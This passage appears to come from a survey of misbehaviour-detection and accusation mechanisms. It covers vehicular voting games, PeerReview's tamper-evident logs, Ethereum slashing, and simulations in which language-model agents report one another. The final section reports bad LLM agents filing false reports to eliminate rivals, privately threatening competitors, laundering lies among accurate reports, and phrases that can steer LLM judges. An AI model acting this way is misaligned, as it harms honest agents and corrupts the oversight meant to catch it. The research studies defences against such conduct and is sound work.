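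Simultaneous choices create a new problem because the game can have more than one Nash equilibrium, meaning an outcome in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Bilogrevic's master's thesis (2009) illustrates this with two players. Suppose that removing an attacker takes both votes, with v at 0.1 and c at 0.5 as before. If both players vote, each loses 0.1. If both abstain, each loses 0.5, but neither gains by voting alone, because it would lose another 0.1 and the attacker would remain. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria. In larger groups there are also many equilibria that differ only in who votes, and every device prefers one in which it abstains.

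OREN adds rewards of b for voting and B for self-sacrifice, which the authority gives after a successful removal. If voting costs v, a successful voter's payoff is b − v, minus an allowance for the risk that other attackers retaliate. If this payoff is positive, every device votes, even if its vote isn't needed. Bilogrevic and colleagues therefore set the reward for voting below its cost in their simulations and used each device's record to decide who should act.

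The record is a counter of the certificates that a device may use up in making accusations. After each accusation, the device's payoff is added to its counter. A device can buy extra certificates to protect its privacy, but these don't raise the counter, so it cannot buy a reputation this way.

A vote to remove a device succeeds if the voters' counters add up to at least the counter of the accused. Two devices with counters of 9 and 6 can remove one with a counter of 14, but five devices with counters of 2 each cannot.

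A good record also makes self-sacrifice cheaper. For a device with counter u, it costs

s = h − g × u

where h and g are set by the system. In the simulations, h was 4.5, B was 1 and c was 0.5. If the highest counter in the group is 10 and there is no risk of retaliation, g is 0.325. The device with the highest counter then pays 1.25 and gets 1 back, so it loses 0.25, which is better than suffering a harm of 0.5. A device with a counter of 9 would lose about 0.58 and prefers to abstain.

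Bilogrevic and colleagues prove that, with rewards set this low, there is always an equilibrium in which the device with the best record sacrifices itself and all the others abstain. Reputation therefore determines who accuses and how much a vote counts, but only an accusation isolates a device. The argument about brief contacts does not apply to this record, because devices announce their counters as soon as one of them makes an accusation.

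Each device then calculates all the equilibria and selects the one with the lowest total cost. If several tie, it selects the one in which the worst-off device loses least. If a tie remains, the device that made the accusation chooses.

OREN coordinates free-riding but does not end it. With the simulated values, a successful voter loses 0.1 and a device that sacrifices itself loses 0.25, while devices that abstain lose nothing. Because these losses are subtracted from the counter, an honest device that often helps to remove attackers gradually gets a worse record than one that always abstains. Larger rewards would prevent this but bring back the unnecessary votes.

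### What the simulations of OREN showed

Bilogrevic and colleagues simulated groups of two to 15 devices, each with a counter between 0 and 10, facing one attacker with a counter of 14, 16 or 18. Under majority voting, the number of votes needed rose with the size of the group. With weighted votes it tended to fall, because a larger group was more likely to include a few devices with high counters. Weighted voting also left far fewer equilibria to choose from. In groups of 15, it had a twenty-fifth as many voting equilibria as majority voting.

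OREN chose voting when two votes were enough and self-sacrifice when more were needed, because two votes cost the group 0.2 and three cost 0.3, while one sacrifice cost 0.25. With majority voting, it switched to self-sacrifice at four devices. With weighted votes and an attacker at 14, it still usually chose voting. When 30% of the nodes were malicious, the risk of retaliation gave one sacrifice a lower cost than two votes.

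The calculation took up to 1.5 seconds on average for ten devices, assuming special hardware at least six times as fast as an ordinary processor of the time. Without that hardware it would have taken at least nine seconds, nearly as long as the longest contacts OREN was designed for.

These results concern the choice between methods of removal and don't measure the methods' accuracy. The accused device was always guilty in the simulations, so they contain no false exclusions, and the calculation also assumes guilt. If a liar started the process and the other devices took part, OREN would remove an honest device just as reliably.

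### Whose costs count, and who knows them

Both games assume that every player minimises its own costs. Raya and colleagues accept that drivers will not make these choices themselves, but expect designers to build in rules that drivers would find acceptable. *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2016) reports Liu and colleagues' objection that manufacturers may minimise their own costs instead of the drivers', which would change the equilibria.

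In the three-car example, if the harm to each car is 0.09, a car that considers only itself abstains. A manufacturer that had built all three would program two of them to vote, because the two votes would lose it 0.2 but prevent a total harm of 0.27. A manufacturer with only one car on the road would still program it to abstain.

Players also need to know the costs and be sure that the accused is guilty. *Local Voting Games for Misbehavior Detection in VANETs in Presence of Uncertainty* (Behfarnia and Eslami, 2019) drops the second assumption. The accused may be innocent, detectors make mistakes, and an attacker can avoid attacking some neighbours in the hope that they will vote for it. Honest nodes that have monitored the accused can vote for or against it, and other honest nodes abstain.

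The model rewards voting when the group reaches the right verdict and punishes abstaining when it doesn't. Both incentives depend on p, the chance of a right verdict. For a node that has detected an attack, voting is better than abstaining if

b × (p² + (1 − p)²) > v

In one of their examples, the reward is 1.5 and the voting cost is 1, so a node votes if p is below about 21% or above about 79%. It abstains in between, even though the outcome is most uncertain there. A larger reward narrows this range, and a reward of more than twice the voting cost eliminates it.

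However, Behfarnia and Eslami found that raising the reward beyond a certain limit made correct verdicts less common, even though more nodes voted. One likely reason is that the reward also attracts votes from nodes the attacker has deliberately spared. These nodes saw nothing wrong when they monitored the attacker, so they vote to clear it.

### Trusting the chip

OREN relies on a tamper-resistant chip in each device to protect the counter and carry out the chosen action. An attacker that broke into its own chip could set its counter to 100. Nine honest devices with counters of at most 10 each could not outvote it.

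A forged counter could also protect an accomplice. If the accomplice is accused, OREN picks the device with the highest counter, here the attacker's, to sacrifice itself, and the attacker's chip doesn't do it. The honest devices would not step in, because the cost of a sacrifice is adjusted to the highest counter in the group. If that counter is 100, the cost to an honest device with a counter of 10 would be almost 4.2 instead of 1.25.

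Ordinary radio failures could have a similar effect. If the chosen device moves out of range before its message gets through, the others will already have decided to abstain.

### Trusting the judge

After a removal, OREN's devices report to the authority, which decides whether to make the ban permanent and can pay rewards or punish unfounded accusations. Bilogrevic and colleagues do not specify how large the punishment should be and assume the authority can establish what happened. Ye and Steinhardt later tested penalties for false reports on language models.

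Chen and colleagues calculate how often the authority has to be right under Zigzag, where the bonus for a justified accusation is a fraction γ of the trust that the accuser temporarily lost. Accusing a guilty node pays on average only if the authority convicts guilty nodes with a probability of more than

1 / (1 + γ)

If the bonus is 10% of the loss, a self-interested agent will make an accusation only if the authority convicts at least 91% of guilty nodes. If the bonus equals the loss, just over 50% is enough.

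However, a larger bonus makes false accusations more attractive. In a network of 80 honest and 20 malicious nodes with equal trust, their formula requires the authority to clear about 26% of innocent nodes when the bonus is 10%, and about 56% when the bonus equals the loss. Below these levels, malicious nodes gain influence by accusing honest ones.

An authority that makes mistakes can still help isolate malicious nodes. Chen and colleagues simulated a network with detectors that were wrong 5% of the time and an authority that was wrong 20% of the time. After three reviews, the malicious nodes' average trust had fallen to 0.05, the level at which Zigzag excludes a node. Temporarily reducing the trust of both accuser and accused to zero after each accusation was slightly faster, but it left honest nodes with much less trust.

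The authority's accuracy also depends on what share of packets malicious nodes drop. In a separate analysis, its judgments were almost perfect when the nodes dropped more than 70%, but it made many more mistakes when they dropped less. Malicious nodes did the most damage over their lifetime by dropping about 20%.

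## Accusations that carry their own proof

Zigzag needs an authority to review accusations because accusers usually can't prove them. If any third party could check the evidence, agents would not need a trusted judge, a minimum number of accusers or a sacrifice from the accuser. PeerReview, a research system from 2007, provides such evidence by checking a node's whole record of messages. Ethereum, a public blockchain, applies the idea more narrowly by punishing participants who sign contradictory statements.

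### Logs that a node cannot rewrite

In *PeerReview* (2007), Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel have every node keep a log of the messages it sends and receives. Each entry gets a hash that also depends on the entry before it:

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ sₖ ‖ tₖ ‖ H(cₖ))

Here H is a hash function, ‖ joins values, and sₖ, tₖ and cₖ are the entry's sequence number, type and content. Changing an old entry therefore changes its hash and every later hash.

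Each message includes a signed copy of the sender's latest hash, which commits the sender to everything in its log so far. The receiver returns its own signed hash with the acknowledgement. If a node later presents a log that doesn't match a hash it signed, anyone can see that it has tampered with the log.

Suppose a server with ten units of storage grants five to client C and eight to client A. Neither client sees anything wrong. The server could try to hide the offence by keeping a separate log for each client, but both clients forward the signed hashes to the server's witnesses, the nodes assigned to check it. The witnesses ask for a single log that contains both hashes, and any log the server invents will contradict one of its own signatures.

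If the server kept one accurate log instead, the witnesses would catch the server by replaying the log. Each witness runs a copy of the software the server should be using, feeds it the recorded inputs and compares the results with the recorded outputs. The results would differ, because the correct software would not grant eight units with only five left. The witness can send the relevant part of the log to any other node, which can repeat the check.

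### Exposed or only suspected

A node that doesn't answer leaves no proof of misbehaviour, because the network may have lost or delayed the message. PeerReview therefore distinguishes exposed nodes, for which others can prove it, from suspected nodes, which have not yet answered a message or a request for their log.

If A complains that B ignored its message, A gives the message to B's witnesses, who forward it to B. Other nodes suspect B until it acknowledges the message. An honest B can clear itself of a false complaint at any time with little more than one reply. *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, by Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, describes evidence as a way to settle "he-said-she-said" situations in which two nodes accuse each other.

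Honest nodes can refuse to deal with suspected nodes, which isolates a silent node until it complies. In one test, 100 clients relayed a video stream to each other. A client that forwarded nothing stopped receiving the stream. Another client, which forwarded content only when its witnesses challenged it, still received most of the stream in time but had to send more traffic than if it had cooperated.

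Nodes eventually delete old log entries, preferably after several months. A suspected node that stays silent until then may become trusted again. An exposed node stays exposed because other nodes can check the proof without the old log.

### Guarantees and their assumptions

PeerReview guarantees completeness and accuracy. Completeness means that every honest node eventually suspects any node that never acknowledges an honest node's message. It also means that if a node breaks the protocol in a way that affects an honest node, every honest node eventually exposes or permanently suspects either the offender or a faulty accomplice. Accuracy means that no honest node ever exposes another honest node or suspects it forever.

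These guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- The software being checked is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same outputs.
- Messages between honest nodes eventually arrive if the sender keeps trying.
- Attackers can't forge signatures or break the hash function.
- Each node has one key tied to one identity, which rules out Sybil attacks and whitewashing.
- Witnesses have a correct copy of the software to compare against.
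- Each node is either honest itself or has at least one honest witness.

If only the last assumption fails, a bad node can escape detection, but its witnesses, unlike colluding voters, still can't frame an honest node.

Haeberlen and colleagues also contrast PeerReview with reputation systems such as EigenTrust, which typically detect only repeated misbehaviour and let a coalition denounce an honest node. PeerReview can act on a single offence. In a test on an email system, three nodes that should have stored an object falsely replied that it didn't exist, and other nodes exposed them after their first false reply.

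### The cost of checking everything

PeerReview's signatures added about 1.5 milliseconds to each request and reply on a file server, where an empty request had taken less than 0.1 milliseconds. The delay matters on a local network but is hardly noticeable over the internet. Replaying other nodes' work adds more overhead. With two witnesses per server, each server had to process its own requests and repeat those of two others, so the number of requests it could handle fell to about a third.

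In the email system, five witnesses per node raised average traffic from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second, and each log grew by 14.4 megabytes an hour. Nodes audited each other every ten seconds. Less frequent audits would reduce the traffic but give offenders more time before they are caught.

When 10% of nodes may be faulty, guaranteeing each node an honest witness requires assigning it 10% of the network as witnesses. With the home internet connections of the time, this limited the email system to about 130 nodes. Much larger networks are possible if they accept a tiny risk that all of a node's witnesses are faulty. With ten random witnesses, that risk is 0.1¹⁰ for each node, or about one in a million that it happens to any of 10,000 nodes. If nodes also forward only a random sample of the signed hashes, Haeberlen and colleagues estimate that the system can grow beyond 10,000 nodes.

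A selfish witness has an incentive to skip its audits. *FullReview* (Diarra, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2014) is a successor designed for networks with selfish nodes. *TNIC* (2025) reduces the number of messages by using trusted network hardware to attest to what each node sent, so, like OREN, it depends on attackers not breaking into the hardware.

### Contradictory votes in Ethereum

Ethereum avoids most of this work by looking for only a few offences, which anyone can prove from two signed messages. Its participants maintain a shared ledger, and anyone can become a validator by depositing a stake of at least 32 ETH (Ethereum's currency). Validators take turns proposing blocks of new entries, one per 12-second slot. They also vote once per epoch, which lasts 32 slots, or 6.4 minutes. Votes count in proportion to stake, so splitting a stake among many identities gives no extra influence.

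A vote links a source, an earlier checkpoint that the validator considers settled, to a later target. After voting 100→101, an honest validator might vote 101→102 in the next epoch. Ethereum punishes three kinds of contradiction, a process known as slashing:

- In a double vote, a validator signs two different votes with the same target epoch, such as 100→101 and 99→101.
- In a surround vote, one vote starts earlier and ends later than another. For example, 99→102 surrounds 100→101.
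- In a double proposal, a validator signs two different blocks for the same slot.

eth2book's *Part 3*, an annotated copy of Ethereum's rules, gives the exact test for surround votes. The first vote surrounds the second if

source₁ < source₂ and target₂ < target₁

The votes 100→101 and 100→102 pass the test because they have the same source. The test needs only the two votes and their signatures, so it does not matter who found them or why.

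These rules are meant to provide what *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) calls accountable safety. If attackers make the network settle on two conflicting histories, cryptographic proof must identify at least a certain number of the attackers, with only a negligible chance of wrongly implicating an honest validator.

### From evidence to forced exit

Anyone who finds two conflicting messages can send them to the network. As *Security Review of Ethereum Beacon Clients* (2021) describes, a validator then includes the evidence in a block, and the other validators check it before accepting the block.

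Ethereum's current rules are in *Electra*, the part of the 2025 Pectra upgrade that covers validators. The validator that proposes the block containing the evidence receives 1/4,096 of the offender's balance, or about 0.0078 ETH for a stake of 32 ETH, even if somebody else found the evidence. Searching for evidence is therefore unpaid, but one searcher is enough to catch an offender, whereas a voting scheme needs several accusers.

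The table shows what happens to a slashed validator with 32 ETH. The figure for missed duties comes from *Playing it Safe*, which assumes that validators have staked 33.3 million ETH in total.

| Stage | Time after the evidence enters a block | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Initial penalty | Immediately | 0.0078 ETH |
| Forced exit from the validator set | About half an hour, or longer if there is a queue | None in itself |
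| Correlation penalty | About 18 days | Depends on how much other stake was slashed |
| Withdrawal of the remaining stake | At least 36 days | About 0.057 ETH in total for missed duties |

The correlation penalty is designed to punish coordinated attacks more than isolated offences. If S is the total stake slashed in the 18 days before and after the offence, and T is the total stake of all active validators, the penalty is

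balance × 3S / T

up to the whole balance. If 39 validators with 32 ETH each are slashed together, each loses only about 0.004 ETH this way. If validators with a third of all stake are slashed, each loses everything.

An isolated offence now costs about 0.065 ETH, or 0.2% of the stake. Before Pectra, the initial penalty alone was 1/32 of the balance, or 1 ETH. *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251* explains that this penalty grew in proportion to the balance, and Pectra raised the maximum balance that counts towards a validator's influence from 32 to 2,048 ETH. Under the old rule, the largest validators would have immediately lost 64 ETH for one mistake, compared with 0.5 ETH now.

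Forced exits share a queue with voluntary ones, and only 256 ETH can leave per epoch. In October 2026, the wallet company MetaMask withdrew 17,000 validators after a security incident. According to Protos' *MetaMask unstakes $1.4B of ETH after validator rewards stolen*, this lengthened the queue from three and a half days to almost two weeks. A validator slashed then would have waited just as long to leave.

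The queue does limited harm because other validators immediately reject a slashed validator's blocks. But *EIP-8045* (D'Amato and Busa, 2025) points out that the network can still select a slashed validator to propose a block, which wastes the slot. After a mass slashing, this could slow the network for a long time. *Gloas*, the draft rules for Ethereum's next upgrade, includes their proposal to stop selecting slashed validators and also speeds up exits. The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* reported in late November 2026 that the upgrade was still on test networks and had no date for the main network.

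Slashing does not prevent whitewashing, since the owner can open a new validator under a new key, but the owner needs another 32 ETH or must wait until the old stake is released. An offender can also try to exit before anyone presents the evidence, but eth2book notes that validators can still be slashed for about 27 hours after they exit.

### How often and how fast validators are caught

*Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) counted 248 slashings up to 15 May 2023, 230 for votes and 18 for block proposals. About 81% came within ten slots, or two minutes, of the offence. Rated's *Slashings*, a running count whose latest listed case is from March 2026, gives a total of 573 validators slashed on 151 different days, with at most 77 in one incident. Those 573 are a tiny share of the network, since 33.3 million ETH would be enough for about a million validators with 32 ETH each.

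Offences that nobody reported are missing from these figures. He and Li (2022) claimed in *Contract Enforcement and Decentralized Consensus* that more than 75% of punishable acts had escaped slashing. An online reply with the same title disputes this. Its author could not verify the claims and set out to check one alleged double vote, by validator 5942, against the original blocks. Because the blocks are public, an outsider could examine the accusation without relying on either side's reputation.

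Ethereum treats a proof the same way whether or not the accuser has been slashed itself. In Rated's figures, the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken has the most slashed validators of any operator, with 108, yet it ranks second for slashings reported, with 38. Under LEAVE, accusations against Kraken could have reduced the weight of its reports.

### Proof of an act and proof of intent

A valid proof shows that a key signed two contradictory messages, but not why. The owner may have attacked the network, a thief may have used the key, or an operator may have run the same validator on two machines as a backup. If the two machines have slightly different versions of the ledger, they can cast different votes in the same epoch.

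On 10 September 2025, Ethereum slashed 40 validators that used SSV, a system for running one validator across several machines. One was slashed first, and the other 39 about an hour and a half later. SSV Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2025) traced the slashings to mistakes in how operators handled keys outside SSV. EthStaker's *Mass Slashing Event 10 Sep 2025* (2025), an incident page for stakers, also attributed them to operator error rather than software. SSV Labs had an interest in clearing its own product, and the two sources are not fully independent because EthStaker linked to SSV Labs' report.

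Rated's *Slashing moderator* likewise describes slashing as often the result of improper set-ups. The September incident accounts for about 7% of all slashed validators in Rated's count. Working out the share of mistakes among the rest would require knowing what each operator was doing at the time, which the signatures do not show.

PeerReview has the same limitation. When Haeberlen and colleagues ran it on the email system, it detected several software bugs that appeared in either the original run or the replay, but not both. An honest node with such a bug would look faulty, and so might one running a different version of the program. PeerReview's guarantee that it never exposes an honest node therefore covers only nodes that follow the reference software exactly.

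Slashing a careless operator's validator is not strictly a false exclusion, because the validator broke Ethereum's rules. But if only deliberate attacks count as misbehaviour, the rate of false exclusion could be very high.

Ethereum penalises isolated offences lightly and simultaneous ones heavily, on the assumption that an attack needs many validators while a mistake usually involves few. This works less well when honest validators all make the same mistake. If a bug in popular software caused validators with a third of all stake to double vote, they would lose their entire stake without having meant any harm. LEAVE has a similar weakness when cars run the same faulty software.

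### Conduct that leaves no proof

Ethereum can prove only its three offences. In the MetaMask incident, the rewards for blocks from 18 validators went to an unknown address. This was probably theft, but sending rewards to the wrong address does not involve two contradictory signatures, so Ethereum could not slash anyone. MetaMask had to notice the problem and withdraw the validators itself.

Being offline is not a slashable offence either. Ethereum deducts a small amount for missed duties and forces a validator out once its balance falls to 16 ETH. The balance works somewhat like a reputation score, since it rises with good service and falls with bad. But an absent validator with 32 ETH loses only about 0.057 ETH every 36 days, so it would stay for more than 25 years unless so many others were also offline that the penalties rose. Polkadot, another blockchain, uses reputation changes and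 disabling alongside slashing, which can take from 0.01% to 100% of a stake (*Offenses and slashes*).

PeerReview covers more kinds of conduct, but only if the software determines what a node should have done. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Its log may show no fault, because the false reading came from outside the software. Readings from nearby stations could cast doubt on the report, but that requires judging which station to believe. Similarly, if a storage network lets members choose how much space to offer, a freeloader can offer none without breaking any rule. The designers could make this a provable offence by setting a minimum, but such a rule is much harder to write for poor advice or a badly written summary.

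Replay is also harder when an agent makes random choices, as language models usually do. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing autonomous agents, builds on PeerReview and records the random seed and a hash of the model so that others can reproduce a run. If an agent writes that a supplier is reliable, a signed log proves that the agent made the claim, and a perfect replay would show that a certain model wrote it, but neither proves that the claim was false or that the agent meant to deceive. Other agents still need someone to judge the claim, or a score based on how the agent's earlier claims turned out.

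## Language-model agents that report one another

Signed logs can't show whether a language model's advice is poor or its advertising misleading, so somebody has to judge that. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, agents report each other's misconduct, and in most versions a small language model checks the reports. The most robust versions also keep a reputation score for the accuser rather than the accused.

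### Three competitions

Each simulation lasts up to 15 rounds. In each round, every agent acts and can also send a private message and report other agents, giving a reason for each report. A removed agent earns nothing for the rest of the run. The others see a list of removed agents but not who reported them.

In the marketing setting, each of 16, 32 or 64 agents advertises a product on a shared platform. A language model simulates 64 users, who each vote for the post they prefer, and an agent's reward is the number of votes it receives. Agents must follow rules adapted from Meta's advertising policies, such as a ban on deceptive claims.

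In the chatbot setting, agents compete in pairs. Both answer the same request, five simulated users choose the better answer, and the winner gets a reward of 1. The rules come from OpenAI's policies and prohibit, for example, helping with illegal activity.

In the fishing setting, 4 to 20 agents share a lake with 3,000 fish, and each can catch up to 100 per round. The stock grows back by at most 225 fish per round, so 16 agents can each catch only about 14 per round without depleting it. If fewer than 100 fish remain, the fishery collapses and all rewards end.

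Half the agents in each simulation are good and half are bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of the bad ones by fine-tuning an existing model on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, none of them related to marketing, chatbots or fishing. In these runs, they similarly fine-tuned the good agents on good advice and secure code.

The other bad agents had no extra training but received hostile instructions. The mildest version told them to win at all costs. Another hinted that they could use the rules to get rid of competitors, and the harshest told them outright to file reports for this purpose.

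Ye and Steinhardt ran each condition with eight random seeds. A larger language model then read the transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and decided which agents had broken the rules. An agent counts as bad if it broke a rule at least once, regardless of its training or instructions, so removing a mostly honest agent that broke a rule once doesn't count as a false exclusion.

### False reports against rivals

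The simplest mechanism, Naive, immediately removes any agent that is reported. The fine-tuned bad agents exploited this in the marketing and chatbot settings, where their reports were false much more often than those of good agents. As a result, Naive removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. Some bad agents explained their motive in their reasoning. One reported an agent with a similar product because "it's always good to eliminate competition".

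In the fishing setting, the same kind of agent made mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt explain this by self-interest. An advertiser gains when any rival disappears, whether or not the rival broke the rules. A fisher loses most from rivals that break the rules by taking too many fish, so accurate reports serve it best.

Among agents given hostile instructions in the marketing and chatbot settings, those told only to win filed somewhat more false reports than good agents. Only those whose instructions hinted at abusing reports filed nearly as many as the fine-tuned agents. In the fishing setting, even the mildest instructions led to so many false reports that most agents were gone within three rounds.

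Fine-tuned versions of GPT-OSS-120B, a model from another family, also filed mostly false reports in the marketing and chatbot settings. Increasing the training data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples led to more false reports, but increasing the number of competitors made no clear difference.

Some of the reports counted as false may have been accurate. When Ye and Steinhardt compared their judge with a more expensive one, theirs missed 20% to 24% of the agents that the other flagged as rule-breakers. It rarely flagged agents that the other judge cleared.

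A few bad agents also threatened competitors in private messages or asked others to report a third agent. The mechanisms don't search for such messages, but the model that checks reports can read them after another agent reports the sender.

### Checking reports before acting on them

The second mechanism, Checked, sends every report to a verifier, a small language model that reads the rules, the accuser's reason and the accused agent's actions in the last three rounds. It outputs 0 for no violation, 0.5 if uncertain and 1 for a clear violation, and only a 1 removes the accused.

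Checking reports prevents many false exclusions, but false accusers face no penalty and can try again in the next round. If the verifier wrongly confirms 5% of false reports, independently each time, a liar that reports the same honest agent in all 15 rounds has a 54% chance of getting it removed.

Backfire, the third mechanism, removes the accuser if the verifier rejects the report. The liar in this example would get only one attempt, with a 5% chance of success. However, an honest agent is also removed if it makes one mistake or if the verifier rejects its accurate report.

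### A score for the accuser

The other two mechanisms, RepVote and EscRepVote, reduce an accuser's influence without removing it. RepVote calculates an agent's reliability as an accuser with a version of the beta formula:

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

where v is the number of its reports that the verifier confirmed and f the number it rejected. A new agent starts at 2/3, or 0.67.

Each report adds the reporting agent's reliability to the accused agent's suspicion total. The verifier checks the accused once this total reaches 0.67, so one report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check. After the check, the total returns to zero and the reliability of every agent that contributed to it goes up or down.

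A high suspicion total therefore leads only to a check, much as a low reputation in the desktop grid led only to closer observation. But the grid's reputation score described the suspected agent itself. Under RepVote, a bad advertiser that never reports anyone keeps a reliability of 0.67, no matter how many rules it breaks.

EscRepVote makes each false report cost more than the previous one:

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

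Ye and Steinhardt set k to 3, so the first false report adds 3 to the denominator, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9. The table follows an accuser with no confirmed reports and gives the number of confirmed reports the accuser would need to get back to 0.67.

| False reports | Reliability, RepVote | Reliability, EscRepVote | Confirmed reports to recover, RepVote | Confirmed reports to recover, EscRepVote |
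|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 6 | 36 |

After three false reports, the accuser would have to report the same agent twice to trigger a check under RepVote and seven times under EscRepVote. Since an agent can report each target only once per round, seven reports take almost half the simulation.

If each failed check counts as one false report, the liar that reports the same honest agent in all 15 rounds would therefore trigger 15 checks under Checked, six under RepVote and four under EscRepVote. Its chance of getting that agent removed would fall from 54% under Checked to 26% under RepVote and 19% under EscRepVote.

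A liar can try to protect its score by mixing in accurate reports, which Ye and Steinhardt call laundering. Under RepVote, an agent can keep its reliability at 0.67 or higher indefinitely as long as no more than a third of its reports are false. A fixed penalty of three per false report would lower this share to a seventh. Because EscRepVote's penalty keeps growing, an agent that makes any fixed share of its reports false will eventually fall below 0.67. Of 300 reports, a liar could make 100 false under RepVote, 42 under the fixed penalty and nine under EscRepVote without falling below that level.

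The growing penalty also affects honest accusers in the long run, because EscRepVote has no forgiveness window. If the verifier rejects one in 20 of an honest agent's reports, the agent's reliability is 0.68 after 100 reports but falls to 0.64 after 120 and 0.54 after 200. The effect hardly matters over 15 rounds, but a permanent system would probably have to discount old mistakes.

### Accuracy of the five mechanisms

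Ye and Steinhardt compared the mechanisms by normalised AUC. After each round, they calculated the share of bad agents and the share of good agents that the mechanism had removed so far. Plotting the share of bad agents against the share of good agents gives a curve that rises steeply if the mechanism removes mainly bad agents. Normalised AUC is the area under this curve divided by the area under the diagonal that random removal would produce, over the same range.

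A score of 1 is therefore no better than chance. If the share of bad agents removed is always three times the share of good agents removed, the score is 3, whether the mechanism ends up removing 60% of bad agents and 20% of good ones or 6% and 2%. The score thus reflects accuracy, but not how many bad agents a mechanism catches or how quickly.

| Setting | Bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
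|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Marketing | Told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing | Given a hint to abuse reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Marketing | Told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbot | Fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbot | Told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
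| Chatbot | Given a hint to abuse reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbot | Told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing | Fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishing | Told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishing | Given a hint to abuse reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishing | Told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

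EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 conditions, and its lowest score was 1.77. It came third in the other condition, 0.01 behind RepVote.

Backfire ranked first in five conditions and EscRepVote in four. In all five of Backfire's, the instructions had hinted at abusing reports or demanded it, and bad agents filed so many false reports that removing the accusers removed many bad agents. But Backfire also had the worst result in the table, 0.72 with fine-tuned agents in the chatbot setting, worse than removing agents at random. Ye and Steinhardt attribute Backfire's false exclusions to honest mistakes by good agents and errors by the verifier.

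A designer who expects many false reports might therefore choose Backfire, but EscRepVote is safer if the kind of bad agent is unknown.

RepVote did best with fine-tuned agents in the fishing setting, where it scored 7.65 and EscRepVote scored 4.47. This may be because bad agents' reports were mostly accurate there, so a harsher penalty for their occasional false reports also suppressed useful information.

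Small differences in the table may be due to chance. When Ye and Steinhardt tested other values of k, they also reran EscRepVote with k = 3, using four seeds instead of eight. It scored 3.40 instead of 2.76 with fine-tuned agents in the marketing setting, and 3.13 instead of 3.93 with chatbot agents told to win. In these tests, k = 3 was the best of four values in six of nine conditions.

### Speed, cost and untested attacks

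In some conditions, EscRepVote removed bad agents more slowly than other mechanisms. It never removes an agent for lying, so a false accuser stays until another agent reports it for breaking a rule and the verifier confirms the report. But it also removes fewer good agents. When marketing agents were told to win, Backfire and EscRepVote removed about the same share of bad agents by the end, but Backfire removed roughly twice the share of good ones.

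Checking takes more computation when the verifier has more text to process. The verifier processed less text with EscRepVote than with Checked in eight of the 12 conditions, with differences from 37% less to 71% more. It also processed less with Backfire than with Checked in nine conditions.

The simulations did not test whitewashing or Sybil attacks, because no agents joined while they ran. Both would probably weaken the reputation mechanisms. An accuser whose reliability has fallen to 0.10 could return under a new name with a reliability of 0.67, and every invented identity could trigger at least one check. A false report would still remove its target only if the verifier made a mistake, but each extra check gives the verifier another chance to make one.

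Bad agents could also try to manipulate the verifier, which reads text written by both the accuser and the accused. Ye and Steinhardt did not test this. Chard and colleagues warn that short phrases embedded in a text can steer language models that act as judges. The scoring guide for their reputation service, Cairn, therefore gives the lowest rating to content written to instruct the agent reading it.

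Agents in an open system rarely divide neatly into good and bad, and they can be penalized without being removed. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that temporary suspension or reduced visibility would do less harm than removal when a report is wrong, but would deter offenders less.

### Ratings and gossip in other experiments

Without a verifier, a system has to rely on most of its members being honest. Chard and colleagues simulated slanderers, which always answer wrongly and give every peer a rating of zero. Cairn wrongly flagged almost no honest agents when slanderers were a clear minority, but it flagged nearly all honest agents as the number of slanderers approached theirs. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, half the agents were bad from the start, but a verifier compared each report with what the accused agent had done.

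Agents can also check each other's work directly if they can do that work themselves. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*, apply Buchegger and Le Boudec's rules for radio networks to language models that answer questions together. In their system, RAPS, each agent has a watchdog, such as another language model, that marks every message the agent receives as acceptable or not. As in the radio networks, agents share ratings and track how reliable each rater is. Agents then send fewer messages to those with poor reputations.

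On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, three adversarial agents tried to mislead two truthful ones. The group answered 83.0% of questions correctly with the reputation system and 33.3% without it. A single model scored 81.7%, so the reputation system prevented nearly all the harm, but the group did only slightly better than one honest agent. With five truthful agents, the group scored 88.2% with the reputation system and 86.9% without it.

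This test measured the effect of misleading reasoning, not of false ratings. RAPS filters out false ratings by dividing the difference between two ratings by their combined uncertainty and comparing the result with a limit. In the earlier radio example, a node with 20 observations of its neighbour accepted a subtle lie because the two estimates differed by only 0.36. That difference is 2.8 times the combined uncertainty, so RAPS would block the lie with a limit of 2. But the cruder lie, told about a stranger, would still pass because the ratings would differ by only 0.8 times their combined uncertainty.

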